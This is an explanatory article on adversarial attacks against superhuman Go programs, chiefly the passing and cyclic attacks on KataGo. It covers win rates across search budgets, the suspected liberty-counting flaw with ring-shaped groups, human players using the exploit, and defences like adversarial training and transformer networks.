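Timbers and colleagues independently developed a very similar attack. Their search also uses the victim's policy on the victim's turns, and in games with hidden cards it samples the opponent's cards with their exact probabilities. In Go, they attacked a replica of AlphaZero that played with 800 visits per move, but the adversary's search modelled the victim using only the victim's policy network.

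The first attacks targeted two versions of the program, which differed in how the value network had been trained. Without a curriculum, the adversary won roughly 20% of its games against the weaker version and 40% against the stronger one, which won about 77% of the games between the two. A developer who compared them only in direct matches would have chosen the version that was easier to exploit.

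Neither figure proves that AlphaZero is exploitable, since both are below one half. But when Timbers and colleagues trained the adversary against AlphaZero with 1 visit, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800, they reported a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published curves as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. Even the lower figure implies an exploitability of at least 0.15.

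This victim's strength is uncertain because the program is proprietary and never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimate, by comparing chains of results against other programs, that with 800 visits it played between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman.

### Altering positions instead of playing

A Go program can also make mistakes in positions that no opponent could steer it into. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that did not affect the result, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. They looked for cases where KataGo played well in the original position but, after the change, chose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. They used KataGo with 800 visits to check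 both whether the added stones were meaningless and how bad the new move was. An average game yielded about 600,000 altered positions, and a quick filter on the attacked program's own output eliminated more than 99% of them.

The table gives the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games that contained at least one such position.

| KataGo's visits | One added stone | One or two added stones |
|---|---|---|
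| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A few visits did not help, and with one added stone KataGo was fooled slightly more often at 5 visits than with no search. At 50 visits the attack worked much less often. In one example, KataGo still missed an obvious capture at 50 visits because its prior for the move had become too small. The experiment did not test more than 50 visits, which is far fewer than strong programs use in serious games.

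The remaining mistakes were also harder for people to recognise. In a sample, amateur players could confirm every wrong move the network made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search.

Lan and colleagues traced many of the errors to the network's reliance on the most recent moves, which KataGo receives as part of its input and which the added stones replace. When they averaged the network's priors with those it gave for a reordered list of moves, the success rate without search fell from 84% to 58% for one stone and from 100% to 89% for two. Both reduced rates are lower than the rates at 25 visits.

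Wang and colleagues object that the altered input is unrealistic, because the move history implies that the victim has just chosen to play a pointless stone. An attacker who could dictate the victim's moves could make it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to lead a program into the positions they found. Exploitability depends only on positions that can arise against the victim's actual play, so their success rates don't measure it directly.

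Critics objected to the early adversary that won by inducing a pass because it would lose if the players removed dead stones before scoring. That objection does not apply to the cyclic attack, which captures the stones on the board.

### Reading a falling win rate

The adversary that exploited passing trained only against victims without search. It needed about 92,000 games and 20 days of computation on one V100 graphics processor, or about 19 seconds per game. The cyclic adversary, which later trained against victims that searched heavily, needed about a million games and 2,223 days, or more than three minutes per game. It played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had in training, but used 14% as much computation.

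Tseng and colleagues measured more directly how the victim's extra search affects the compute needed for an attack, using a version of KataGo that they had trained against a series of adversaries. After about 500 V100 GPU-days of training, a new adversary won over 60% of games against this victim at 256 visits. Reaching 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the compute, mostly because the training games were longer. If compute kept rising in proportion to the number of visits, attacking a victim with a million visits would require about two million V100 GPU-days, over 100 times what KataGo's own training took. With so much compute required, a failed attack would be weak evidence that the victim cannot be exploited.

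An attacker can avoid much of this computation if the exploit carries over to higher search. The cyclic adversary never trained against a victim using more than 131,072 visits, yet it still won most of its games against one using ten million. When an adversary does stop winning at higher search, the victim may be judging the dangerous positions better, or it may just play differently from the one the adversary trained against. The adversary's model of the victim may also have become less accurate, as it had at 8 visits in the passing attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that a victim with more search may also form fewer cyclic groups without understanding them any better, much as a person who hates mushrooms rarely eats a poisonous one.

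An adversary can specialise so closely in one opponent that it often loses to a weaker one. As the passing adversary trained against KataGo's strongest network, its win rate against an older, weaker network fell to about 22%. The cyclic adversary, which used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero. But the team's expert, playing the same strategy by hand, beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits per move.

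One way to separate these explanations is to test the victim without the adversary. The experimenter can return to the last position in a lost game where the victim could still have won, give the victim more visits there, and see whether it finds a winning move.

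## The cyclic attack on KataGo as its search grows

Wang and colleagues found two exploits in the same KataGo network. The passing attack fails once KataGo searches a few dozen visits per move, but the cyclic attack still works at ten million.

### The passing attack

The adversary in the passing attack takes one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones in the areas that KataGo controls. A human would call those stones dead and KataGo far ahead. But under the rules that KataGo trained with, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. A few stones can therefore keep a large territory from counting until KataGo captures them. If both players pass before that happens, the adversary wins with its corner.

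Wang and colleagues examined 250 games against KataGo without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247, and it won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. KataGo was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

Refuting this mistake takes only two moves, because the game ends once KataGo and then the adversary pass. A search that follows this line scores the finished game by the rules instead of relying on the network's wrong estimate. Without search, KataGo lost 1,047 of 1,048 games. At 8 visits the adversary still won 15.3% of games with A-MCTS-S and 87.8% with A-MCTS-R, but at 16 visits A-MCTS-R won only 8%, and from 32 visits neither worked. At 8 visits, giving the A-MCTS-S adversary more search of its own did not raise its win rate.

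Cruder exploits stop working with even less search. The team wrote four simple programs that play random moves, random moves near the edge, a spiral inwards from the edge, or a mirror image of the opponent's last move. The edge program won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search. None of the four worked well once KataGo had 4 visits. Without search, an older KataGo network lost every game to the random and edge programs, but it also became much harder to beat at 4 visits.

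When the team published the passing attack in November 2022, it was the only exploit they had. Readers soon pointed out online that a larger search budget stops it. A member of the team agreed, but said they were already working on attacks that did not depend on how the game ends. The cyclic attack came out of that work.

The rule that the team added to block the passing trick left KataGo about as strong as before. Without search, the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, and with 2,048 visits it won 461 of 1,000. But the rule also created a weakness, because a program that may not pass must eventually play in a seki, a position where two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever fills one loses their own group. Another adversary, which started from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions and beat the patched program consistently,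 but it lost to the original.

### The stages of the cyclic attack

The team's Go expert described a typical game, in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that before move 10, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human would also have had a large advantage in that position.

At move 20 the adversary began building a small block of stones in one quarter of the board. The block had too little room to live, so by ordinary standards it was dead. Elsewhere the adversary played close to the edge and left the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects this prepares the next stage. KataGo is so strong in the centre that it often doesn't answer when the adversary plays there.

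KataGo's stones then closed around the block and joined up behind it to form a cyclic group. From move 74, the adversary took more than 100 moves to surround this ring, using the "dead" stones to help. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the group at any time with a simple move and would have won by a huge margin. The expert thought that someone who had played for a few months might have found such a move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 the group could not escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not make up the loss.

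In games like this one, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game. It often collapses only one move before the capture.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, has suggested that the network rates ring-shaped groups as very safe because it counts the same liberties several times. A convolutional network has to pass a count of a group's liberties along its stones from one layer to the next. In a tree-shaped group the count comes to an end, but in a ring it can go round again, and Wu's hypothesis is that the network does not detect when the count has returned to a point it already includes.

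The team built pairs of positions to test how much the ring matters. In one pair, taken from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring but changes the score by at most one point and leaves the best moves and the number of liberties the same. Many versions of KataGo still gave the two positions very different values. Inside the network, the differences were concentrated in two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26, and they disappeared in a control pair where the ring was already broken in both positions. This supports the idea that the ring itself causes the error, but doesn't confirm the double counting.

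It also explains why search has trouble with the attack. Almost every position in the search tree still contains the ring, so averaging does not remove the error. The error disappears only in lines that play out the capture. The passing trick took only two passes to reach that point, but a cyclic capture takes several accurate moves by the adversary, and KataGo's network predicts that the group will live.

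The attack also needs a large enough board. The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, but it only builds rings and wins on boards of at least 12 by 12.

### Win rates from no search to ten million visits

The table shows the results against the strongest well-tested KataGo network of 2022. In every row the adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
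|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | yes | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 1 (no search) | no | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| 4,096 | no | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1,000,000 | no | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | no | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The intervals use the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method. For the last row, the lower end is the true win rate $p$ at which an adversary would win 36 or more of 50 games only 2.5% of the time:

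$$\sum_{i=36}^{50}\binom{50}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{50-i} = 0.025,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.575$. The upper end, 0.838, is the rate at which 36 or fewer wins would be equally rare.

The adversary's win rate really does fall between 4,096 and a million visits, since the intervals are far apart. The fall from 82% at a million visits to 72% at ten million could easily be luck, because the difference is five games out of 50. The lower end of the last interval is still above one half, so the adversary very probably wins more often than not at ten million visits. If each side took each colour equally often, the point estimate implies that KataGo's exploitability at ten million visits is at least 0.22 out of a maximum of 0.5, and the lower end of the interval implies at least about 0.07.

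*Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the paper, shows eight of the games at ten million visits. The adversary won six, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. Close games are rare because the adversary gives up most of the board to build the ring, and it either regains that area through the capture or is left with almost nothing.

The adversary does not win by searching well. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more visits did not help and may have hurt. When KataGo used ten million visits, it searched more than 16,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary.

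The team ran the ten-million-visit search on 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in a reasonable time. This probably weakened KataGo slightly, because threads choose their paths before they have each other's results. A program with many threads therefore tends to play somewhat worse than one that makes the same number of visits one after another. A single-threaded search might have lost fewer games.

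### How strong KataGo is at these visit counts

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength by linking it to human ratings through a chain of other programs. They started from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins over professionals at 80,000 visits per move and assumed that it would win at least 90% of its games against the best living player, who was rated 3,845. That gives ELF OpenGo a rating of at least 4,245. ELF OpenGo's final network was about 150 points stronger, and an early KataGo network was about as strong as that final network.

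The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against this early network with 1,600 visits, so it was about 823 points weaker. Raising the early network from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about another 834 points. Subtracting both gaps from 4,395 leaves about 2,740, the level of a weak professional. Rankings on an online Go server similarly placed KataGo without search at a level comparable to one of the top 100 players in Europe.

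With 8 visits, KataGo's estimated rating rises to about 3,060, which would place it among the top 500 players in the world. Beyond 128 visits it is stronger than any human, and at 512 visits its rating is about 4,500, more than 600 points above the top player's.

The calculation has two weaknesses. A record of 20 wins and no losses shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true win rate is above 83%, not 90%. The calculation also assumes that rating gaps add up from one program to the next, which fails for the adversary because it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. But an error of a few hundred points would not change the conclusion at 4,096 visits, let alone at ten million.

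KataGo takes more than an hour per move at ten million visits. The eight games on the team's website lasted 385 moves on average, and KataGo made about half of those moves. At that speed, on one computer, a single game would take about eight days and the 50-game match more than a year.

Each doubling of search gained KataGo roughly a quarter as many Elo points against the adversary as against ordinary opponents. A win rate $w$ corresponds to an Elo gap of $400\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$, so the adversary's lead was about 620 points at 4,096 visits, where it won 97.3% of games, and about 160 at ten million visits, where it won 72%. The two visit counts are a little over 11 doublings apart, so KataGo gained about 40 points per doubling. The early network's 834-point gain in ordinary games comes to about 150 points per doubling. The comparison is rough because the two per-doubling figures come from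 different networks and the second is an extrapolation.

If the trend continued in a straight line, KataGo would win half of its games at about 160 million visits, which would take at least 16 hours per move. Given the uncertainty in the 72% result alone, the number of visits needed could be anywhere from about 20 million to 7 billion.

### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary also won some games against programs it had never trained against. It beat Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, in 8 of 132 games (6.1%), and ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000, in 5 of 142 (3.5%). At these settings, both programs won most games against the 2022 KataGo network using 128 visits, so they were very probably superhuman. Against both programs, the adversary still predicted its opponent's moves with KataGo's network.

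These win rates are low, but no amateur would win 3.5% of ordinary games against such a program, and the adversary plays like a novice. The team ran it on the KGS Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. A team member who is a novice at Go beat it in both published games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary used KataGo to predict its human opponents' moves, but the team doubts that a better model of them would have changed much, because the adversary does poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

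Games played without any adversary program give stronger evidence that the weakness is shared. The team's Go expert studied the adversary's game records and then played the attack by hand. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, the expert had the inner block in place by move 36. By move 95, completing the ring was KataGo's best move, so a program could not avoid the danger simply by refusing to form rings. The expert had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Leela Zero, also with 100,000 visits, could still have saved itself at move 156 by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it did not, and it resigned at move 199.

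The expert also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, an independently run KataGo bot that was then the strongest on the server. The expert then gave the bot 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones and won each time. In the nine-stone game, the expert had surrounded the bot's group by move 141, but the encirclement had many flaws, and the bot could easily have lived inside it or captured key stones. The bot resigned at move 227.

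Other players have since used the cyclic attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A human attacker cannot query the program's network or simulate its search, so the attack doesn't depend on one memorised sequence of moves or on predicting KataGo's replies exactly. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks trained by self-play, so these results can't show whether the network's design or its training makes them vulnerable.

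The human wins are a much smaller sample than the adversary's, and none of them was against a program with millions of visits.

### Shin Jinseo's match in July 2026

Human players have also beaten KataGo without the cyclic attack, but only with a head start. In July 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jinseo, ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. He resigned the first after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Two days later he won the second by 4.5 points. Another report in the same newspaper, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), called this the first win by a professional in an official game against KataGo. Shin won the third game by 11.5 points on 21 July, and with it the match.

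김 (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승*, reports that KataGo ran on a dedicated system from the online Go platform Tygem with four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours per game. 김 does not give the number of visits. At ten million visits per hour, KataGo would make about 55,000 visits in 20 seconds, and even ten times that would be a small fraction of the largest search in the 2022 tests.

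Neither 김 nor 羊城晚报 mentions a cyclic group or any other known exploit. Both describe Shin as trying to keep the lead he started with. He had announced beforehand that he would avoid complicated fights and play for territory. In the second game he chose the Flying Dagger, a long and complicated opening that has caused trouble for Go programs in the past. Wu had already added a large collection of its variations to KataGo's training, which makes it less likely that Shin meant it as an exploit. According to 羊城晚报, he chose it because it settles a large part of the board early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up.

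The margins fit this account. 羊城晚报 puts the value of two stones at about 17 points. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin began the third game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. 김 instead describes the 18.5 points as a bonus given to KataGo, but that would have roughly cancelled out the two stones, which does not fit the 99% estimate. By 信報's figure, KataGo won back about 7 points in the third game and, if the starting lead was the same, about 14 in the second. KataGo outplayed the best human player in both games he won, but not by enough to overcome his starting lead.

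After the match, Shin said that KataGo's pursuit of perfect play can be a weakness because it does not gamble when it is behind. This is consistent with a search that assumes the opponent plays like KataGo and so gives a low value to traps that KataGo would avoid, even if a tired human might fall into them.

The match therefore provides little evidence about exploits, although some coverage suggested otherwise. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published in September 2026, described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo. Wang and colleagues' expert had beaten it more than three years earlier, and had given a KataGo bot nine stones, whereas Shin received two.

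### Ke Jie's remarks in August 2026

Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, described something much closer to the cyclic attack in a livestream in August 2026. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said that people can now beat the best Go programs because someone has found their weakness. In his account, the human pretends to be stupid and plays chaotic moves, and the program follows along and is gradually worn down. Ke said this works even after giving the program nine stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

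He also said that researchers first used a very weak program to beat strong ones, and that humans then found they could do the same. This matches the history of the cyclic attack, including the nine stones, so he was probably talking about it. But he made these remarks on a livestream, and the report of them doesn't specify a current program, an amount of search or a particular game.

Chaotic play alone is also not enough. The program that played random moves failed once KataGo had 4 visits, whereas in the cyclic attack the attacker must build the inner block, surround the ring and keep enough of the board to win after the capture. Ke's claim about AlphaGo can't be checked without the program he played. Timbers and colleagues exploited a replica of its successor, AlphaZero, so it is plausible that AlphaGo had weaknesses too, but not necessarily this one.

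## How much search KataGo needs to see the danger

The cyclic adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and 72% at ten million. The drop suggests that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings, but KataGo could also win more often without judging them any better. Wang and colleagues therefore tested KataGo without the adversary, measuring how much search it needed to find the saving move in positions from games it had lost.

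### Winning more without judging better

The adversary models KataGo as playing without search, so it predicts KataGo's replies less accurately as KataGo searches more. The adversary's own network also becomes less reliable in the unfamiliar positions that the extra search leads to.

KataGo may also avoid a trap without recognising it. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating later KataGo networks that played without search, but its win rate against the oldest network in its curriculum had started to fall. The team's Go expert thought that the old network judged the positions no better than the later ones. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. In six of the ten adversary losses that the expert examined, KataGo broke out of the encirclement with moves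 that could equally have been routine ways of finishing a won game.

### Ten lost positions

The expert reviewed games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to an older cyclic adversary. That adversary had trained against victims using at most 256 visits. In each of ten games, the expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won with best play by both sides. The expert chose positions with clearly right and wrong moves, because KataGo can often make a threat that the opponent must answer, which postpones the decision without changing it. The team then gave KataGo more visits in each position and recorded the move it ranked first.

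| KataGo's visits | Saving move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is all failures because the team chose games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits. In the other rows, KataGo's judgement clearly improves. The three effects above cannot explain the improvement, because the ring is already on the board and there is no adversary to surprise. At ten million visits per hour, 500,000 visits take about three minutes, which is practical in a slow game.

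The test doesn't account for the randomness in KataGo's search, so one changed answer means little. In one position, KataGo found the saving move at 50,000 visits, chose an inconclusive move at 100,000, and chose the saving move again at 250,000.

The team also tested six positions from other games against the same adversary in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance to save itself. Even these short traps took a lot of search. KataGo found the saving move in none of the positions with 5,000 visits, two with either 50,000 or 100,000, four with 250,000 and five with 500,000. In the sixth, it missed the move with a million visits but found it with 2.5 million and with ten million.

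### A billion visits

Wang and colleagues then took five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. As before, each position was the last from which KataGo could still have won. With a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. At ten million visits per hour, each search would take about four days.

Five positions are a small sample. If a billion visits solved 45% of such positions, it would still fail on all five about 5% of the time. But a thousand times the original search rescued none of these positions, while in the first test about 300 times the original search rescued eight out of ten.

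The two sets of positions came from differently trained adversaries. Training rewards an adversary only for beating the victims it trains against, and a shallow trap can beat a victim with 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits, so it had to learn traps that a much larger search would miss. The eight rescued positions therefore don't show that 500,000 visits protect KataGo against the cyclic attack in general.

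To check whether the later traps were longer, the team sampled 25 wins by the older adversary against KataGo with 1,600 visits and 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo with ten million visits. For each game, they counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself. They assumed the fastest possible capture but included any delaying moves KataGo had actually played, since those could also have diverted the search. They replaced one game that involved an unusually complicated fight.

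The average was 6.36 moves in the first group (standard deviation 2.87) and 8.36 in the second (2.69). The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.87^2 + 2.69^2}{25}} \approx 0.79,$$

so the gap of two moves is about 2.5 standard errors, and a t-test gives $p = 0.014$. The expert also found the later positions more complex, with more plausible moves to consider.

Part of this gap may come from how the games were selected. The sample contains only the adversary's wins, and KataGo with ten million visits probably escaped most of the shorter traps. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect can't be large, because the adversary won about three quarters of the games. But six of the 25 traps in the first group were only three moves long, and KataGo would probably have solved them with ten million visits. Without those six, the first group's average rises from 6.36 to about 7.4, so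 selection could account for half of the gap.

A tree search can need far more visits to see a danger two moves further away. If the search sends a tenth of its visits to the right continuation at every step, one visit in a million reaches the end of a six-move line and one in 100 million reaches the end of an eight-move line. A billion visits would then reach the capture after eight moves only about ten times, far too few to change an average built from hundreds of millions of favourable results. The real shares vary from move to move, and nobody measured them in these positions.

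The search may also spread its visits thinly because KataGo is so far ahead that almost every move looks winning. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, a user reported that in one position from an adversary game, every legal move had at least 50 visits after 10,000 in total. With 150 legal moves, that would use three quarters of the visits.

### KataGo's estimate of its chances

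KataGo's estimated chance of winning often collapses only one move before the capture, when its group has usually been beyond saving for several moves. Wang and colleagues scored the estimates by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. The score is 0.01 when $p$ is 99%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. In games that the adversary won against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the average score stayed high for most of the game and fell close to the level of KataGo's games against itself only about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

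For much of that time, KataGo's position was winning, since it could still have saved the group. A 99% estimate would have been right for a player who went on to make the saving move. KataGo's value network learned to predict results from self-play games, where the opponent hardly ever attacked a ring. Once the last chance to save the group has passed, the estimate is wrong about the position itself.

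In some games, KataGo's estimate swings back and forth before it settles. In one game, it changed suddenly several times between moves 248 and 272, during a ko, a fight over a point that both sides can keep recapturing after playing elsewhere. The adversary's estimate moved slowly over the same moves and stayed less confident.

### The channels in layer 26

When a single stone breaks a ring, two or three channels of layer 26 change the most. Each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in a position they built by hand and in one based on a game against the adversary, where the ring was safe. The same channels stood out each time, though less when the ring was safe. Their values changed across the whole board, including at points far from the ring.

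The team also compared nine versions of KataGo's network from successive points in training. The last two had trained on some positions from the cyclic attack. When all nine evaluated the same ring without search, they differed little up to about layer 11. The latest version diverged from the others after that, most clearly from layers 21 and 22 onwards. In layer 26, its new training had changed the same channels that change when the ring is broken.

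These channels are therefore related to how the network judges rings, but the error may start before them, because the retrained network already differs from the older ones several layers earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest the channels as a possible target for intervention. Changing the channels' values directly and checking whether the network's evaluation changes would better test whether they cause the mistake.

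### Depth does not explain the misjudgement

One explanation is that the capture lies too far ahead for the search. The adversary's early cyclic attacks partly support this, since they often left fewer than three moves before the capture and did poorly against KataGo with search.

The length of a trap affects how much search KataGo needs to correct the network's mistake, but the mistake must have another cause. A three-move capture is not deep by KataGo's standards. With 512 visits KataGo is far stronger than any human, yet 5,000 visits solved none of the six short traps. Depth also can't explain why changing a single stone to break the ring leads to a very different evaluation.

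### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu explained his double-counting hypothesis most fully in the discussion under a 2023 essay, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. In his account, the network counts liberties by passing a running total in one direction from stone to neighbouring stone, adding each stone's own liberties along the way.

Suppose a group is a straight line of 20 stones with eight liberties. The network counts each liberty once, from one direction or the other, so the total stays at eight however many layers the network has. If the line closes into a ring, a message travels all the way round in 20 steps and then starts adding the same liberties again. After 40 steps it has gone round twice, and the messages travelling in the two directions together give a count of about 32 liberties. If the surrounding group has ten liberties, the ring is losing the race, but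 the network would evaluate it as winning easily.

A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. That takes more of the network's capacity, and training puts little pressure on the network to learn it if the simple method almost always works. Wu estimated that large rings not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they appear constantly in training and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

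The essay questions whether this is the whole story, since KataGo solves other problems where a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this suggests the ring itself is the cause. When he edited positions so that a group still surrounded its opponent but no longer connected back to itself, the misjudgement disappeared. It didn't matter whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the ring. Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right. These tests show that closing the ring matters, but they don't show that the network counts liberties in this way.

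A similar problem may affect how the network judges eyes, which are empty points enclosed by a group. A group with two real eyes cannot be captured. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a common rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of its four diagonal corners. The rule usually works because the stones around such an eye are not securely connected. In a ring-shaped group, they can be connected around the ring, so two eyes that look false may keep the group alive. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon, and it also confuses people at first.

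This mistake would make a ring look weaker than it is, the opposite of what double counting would do. A contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS* said that a network that hasn't learned a concept will make errors in both directions. Another user noticed that KataGo sometimes failed to kill one of the adversary's rings and started a complicated ko fight instead. Overcounting liberties could also explain that, because it would make the ring look safer than it was.

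### Network design, self-play and missing examples

Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reimplementation of AlphaZero, on ring positions, and all of them made the same large errors as KataGo. All four programs use convolutional networks and train by self-play, so either could be the cause. Tseng and colleagues found that a program with a transformer network, which doesn't rely on convolutions, also loses to cyclic attacks. They concluded that convolutions were not the cause and named self-play as a likely remaining candidate. A program that only plays against itself may never correct a faulty rule, because both sides share it.

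But the error also appears without self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks among its ten blocks, which let every point use information from the whole board in one step.

They tested the convolutional and mixed networks on 24 games from Wang and colleagues' website. Each network predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means undecided. A completely wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0 has a squared error of 1. The convolutional network's squared error averaged 2.58, much worse than always predicting 0, while the mixed network's averaged 1.07.

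Both networks then played the cyclic adversary 30 times from each of the 24 openings in which the ring was already on the board. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games, and the mixed network lost 24%. The adversary had not trained against either network, so even 24% may understate how exploitable the mixed network is.

These results suggest that neither convolution nor self-play is necessary for the error. A shortage of examples best fits all the cases, because human games and self-play games both contain very few large rings. The network's design still matters, since the mixed network learned much more about rings from the same games. Wu also reported that after KataGo's developers started a few tenths of a percent of its training games from ring positions, its evaluations of many such positions changed sharply within two months, which also points to missing examples.

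In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that people can often understand the idea after a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of many separate cases. Ring fights differ in the number of liberties on each side, the size of the eyes, which liberties the groups share, and whether there is a ko. A network can learn to judge most of these cases and still fail on a particular combination. One contributor to the forum discussion was more hopeful and argued that the network only needs a roughly correct idea of rings, because search can fill in the gaps.

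## Search combined with networks trained against the attack

KataGo's developers have partly repaired its network, so researchers can test whether search removes the remaining weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues attacked two of the repaired networks and tried two defences of their own. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, then measured how often the adversaries won as the program searched more.

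### Three defences

Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its training games from ring positions, 0.08% at first and more as players found new kinds of ring online. Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network of December 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024.

*Early adversarial training*, a page on the website about the attack, also reports a test of an earlier network, from May 2023. Without any search, this network beat the original cyclic adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games. After further training, the adversary built its ring at the middle of one side instead of in a corner, and it won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 (17.5%), although with so few games the true rate could be from about 7% to 33%.

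Tseng and colleagues' own version of adversarial training ran for nine rounds, beginning with the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round they trained the victim until it stopped improving against the current adversary, then froze the victim and trained the adversary until the adversary won most games again or that round's compute ran out. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to keep its general strength. With 256 visits, it quickly learned to beat each new adversary in over 95% of games but rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary plays badly. After nine rounds it could also beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. It lost a little ordinary strength, and the 2022 network won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

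The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues trained it from scratch on its own games, using about 3% of the compute used to train the 2022 KataGo network. They estimate its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating any human had reached, and at 3,974 with 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger, the opening that KataGo's developers had to train KataGo on separately.

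### Results of the new adversaries

Each adversary in the table used 600 visits per move. The last column compares the compute that went into the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute that went into the victim. A dash means no stated win rate for that visit count.

| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
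| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | cyclic, trained further | – | 47% | 17.5% (at 100,000) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "continuous" | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | "big" | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | "atari" | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
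| After nine rounds | "stall" | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer | cyclic, trained further | – | – | 78% | 467% |

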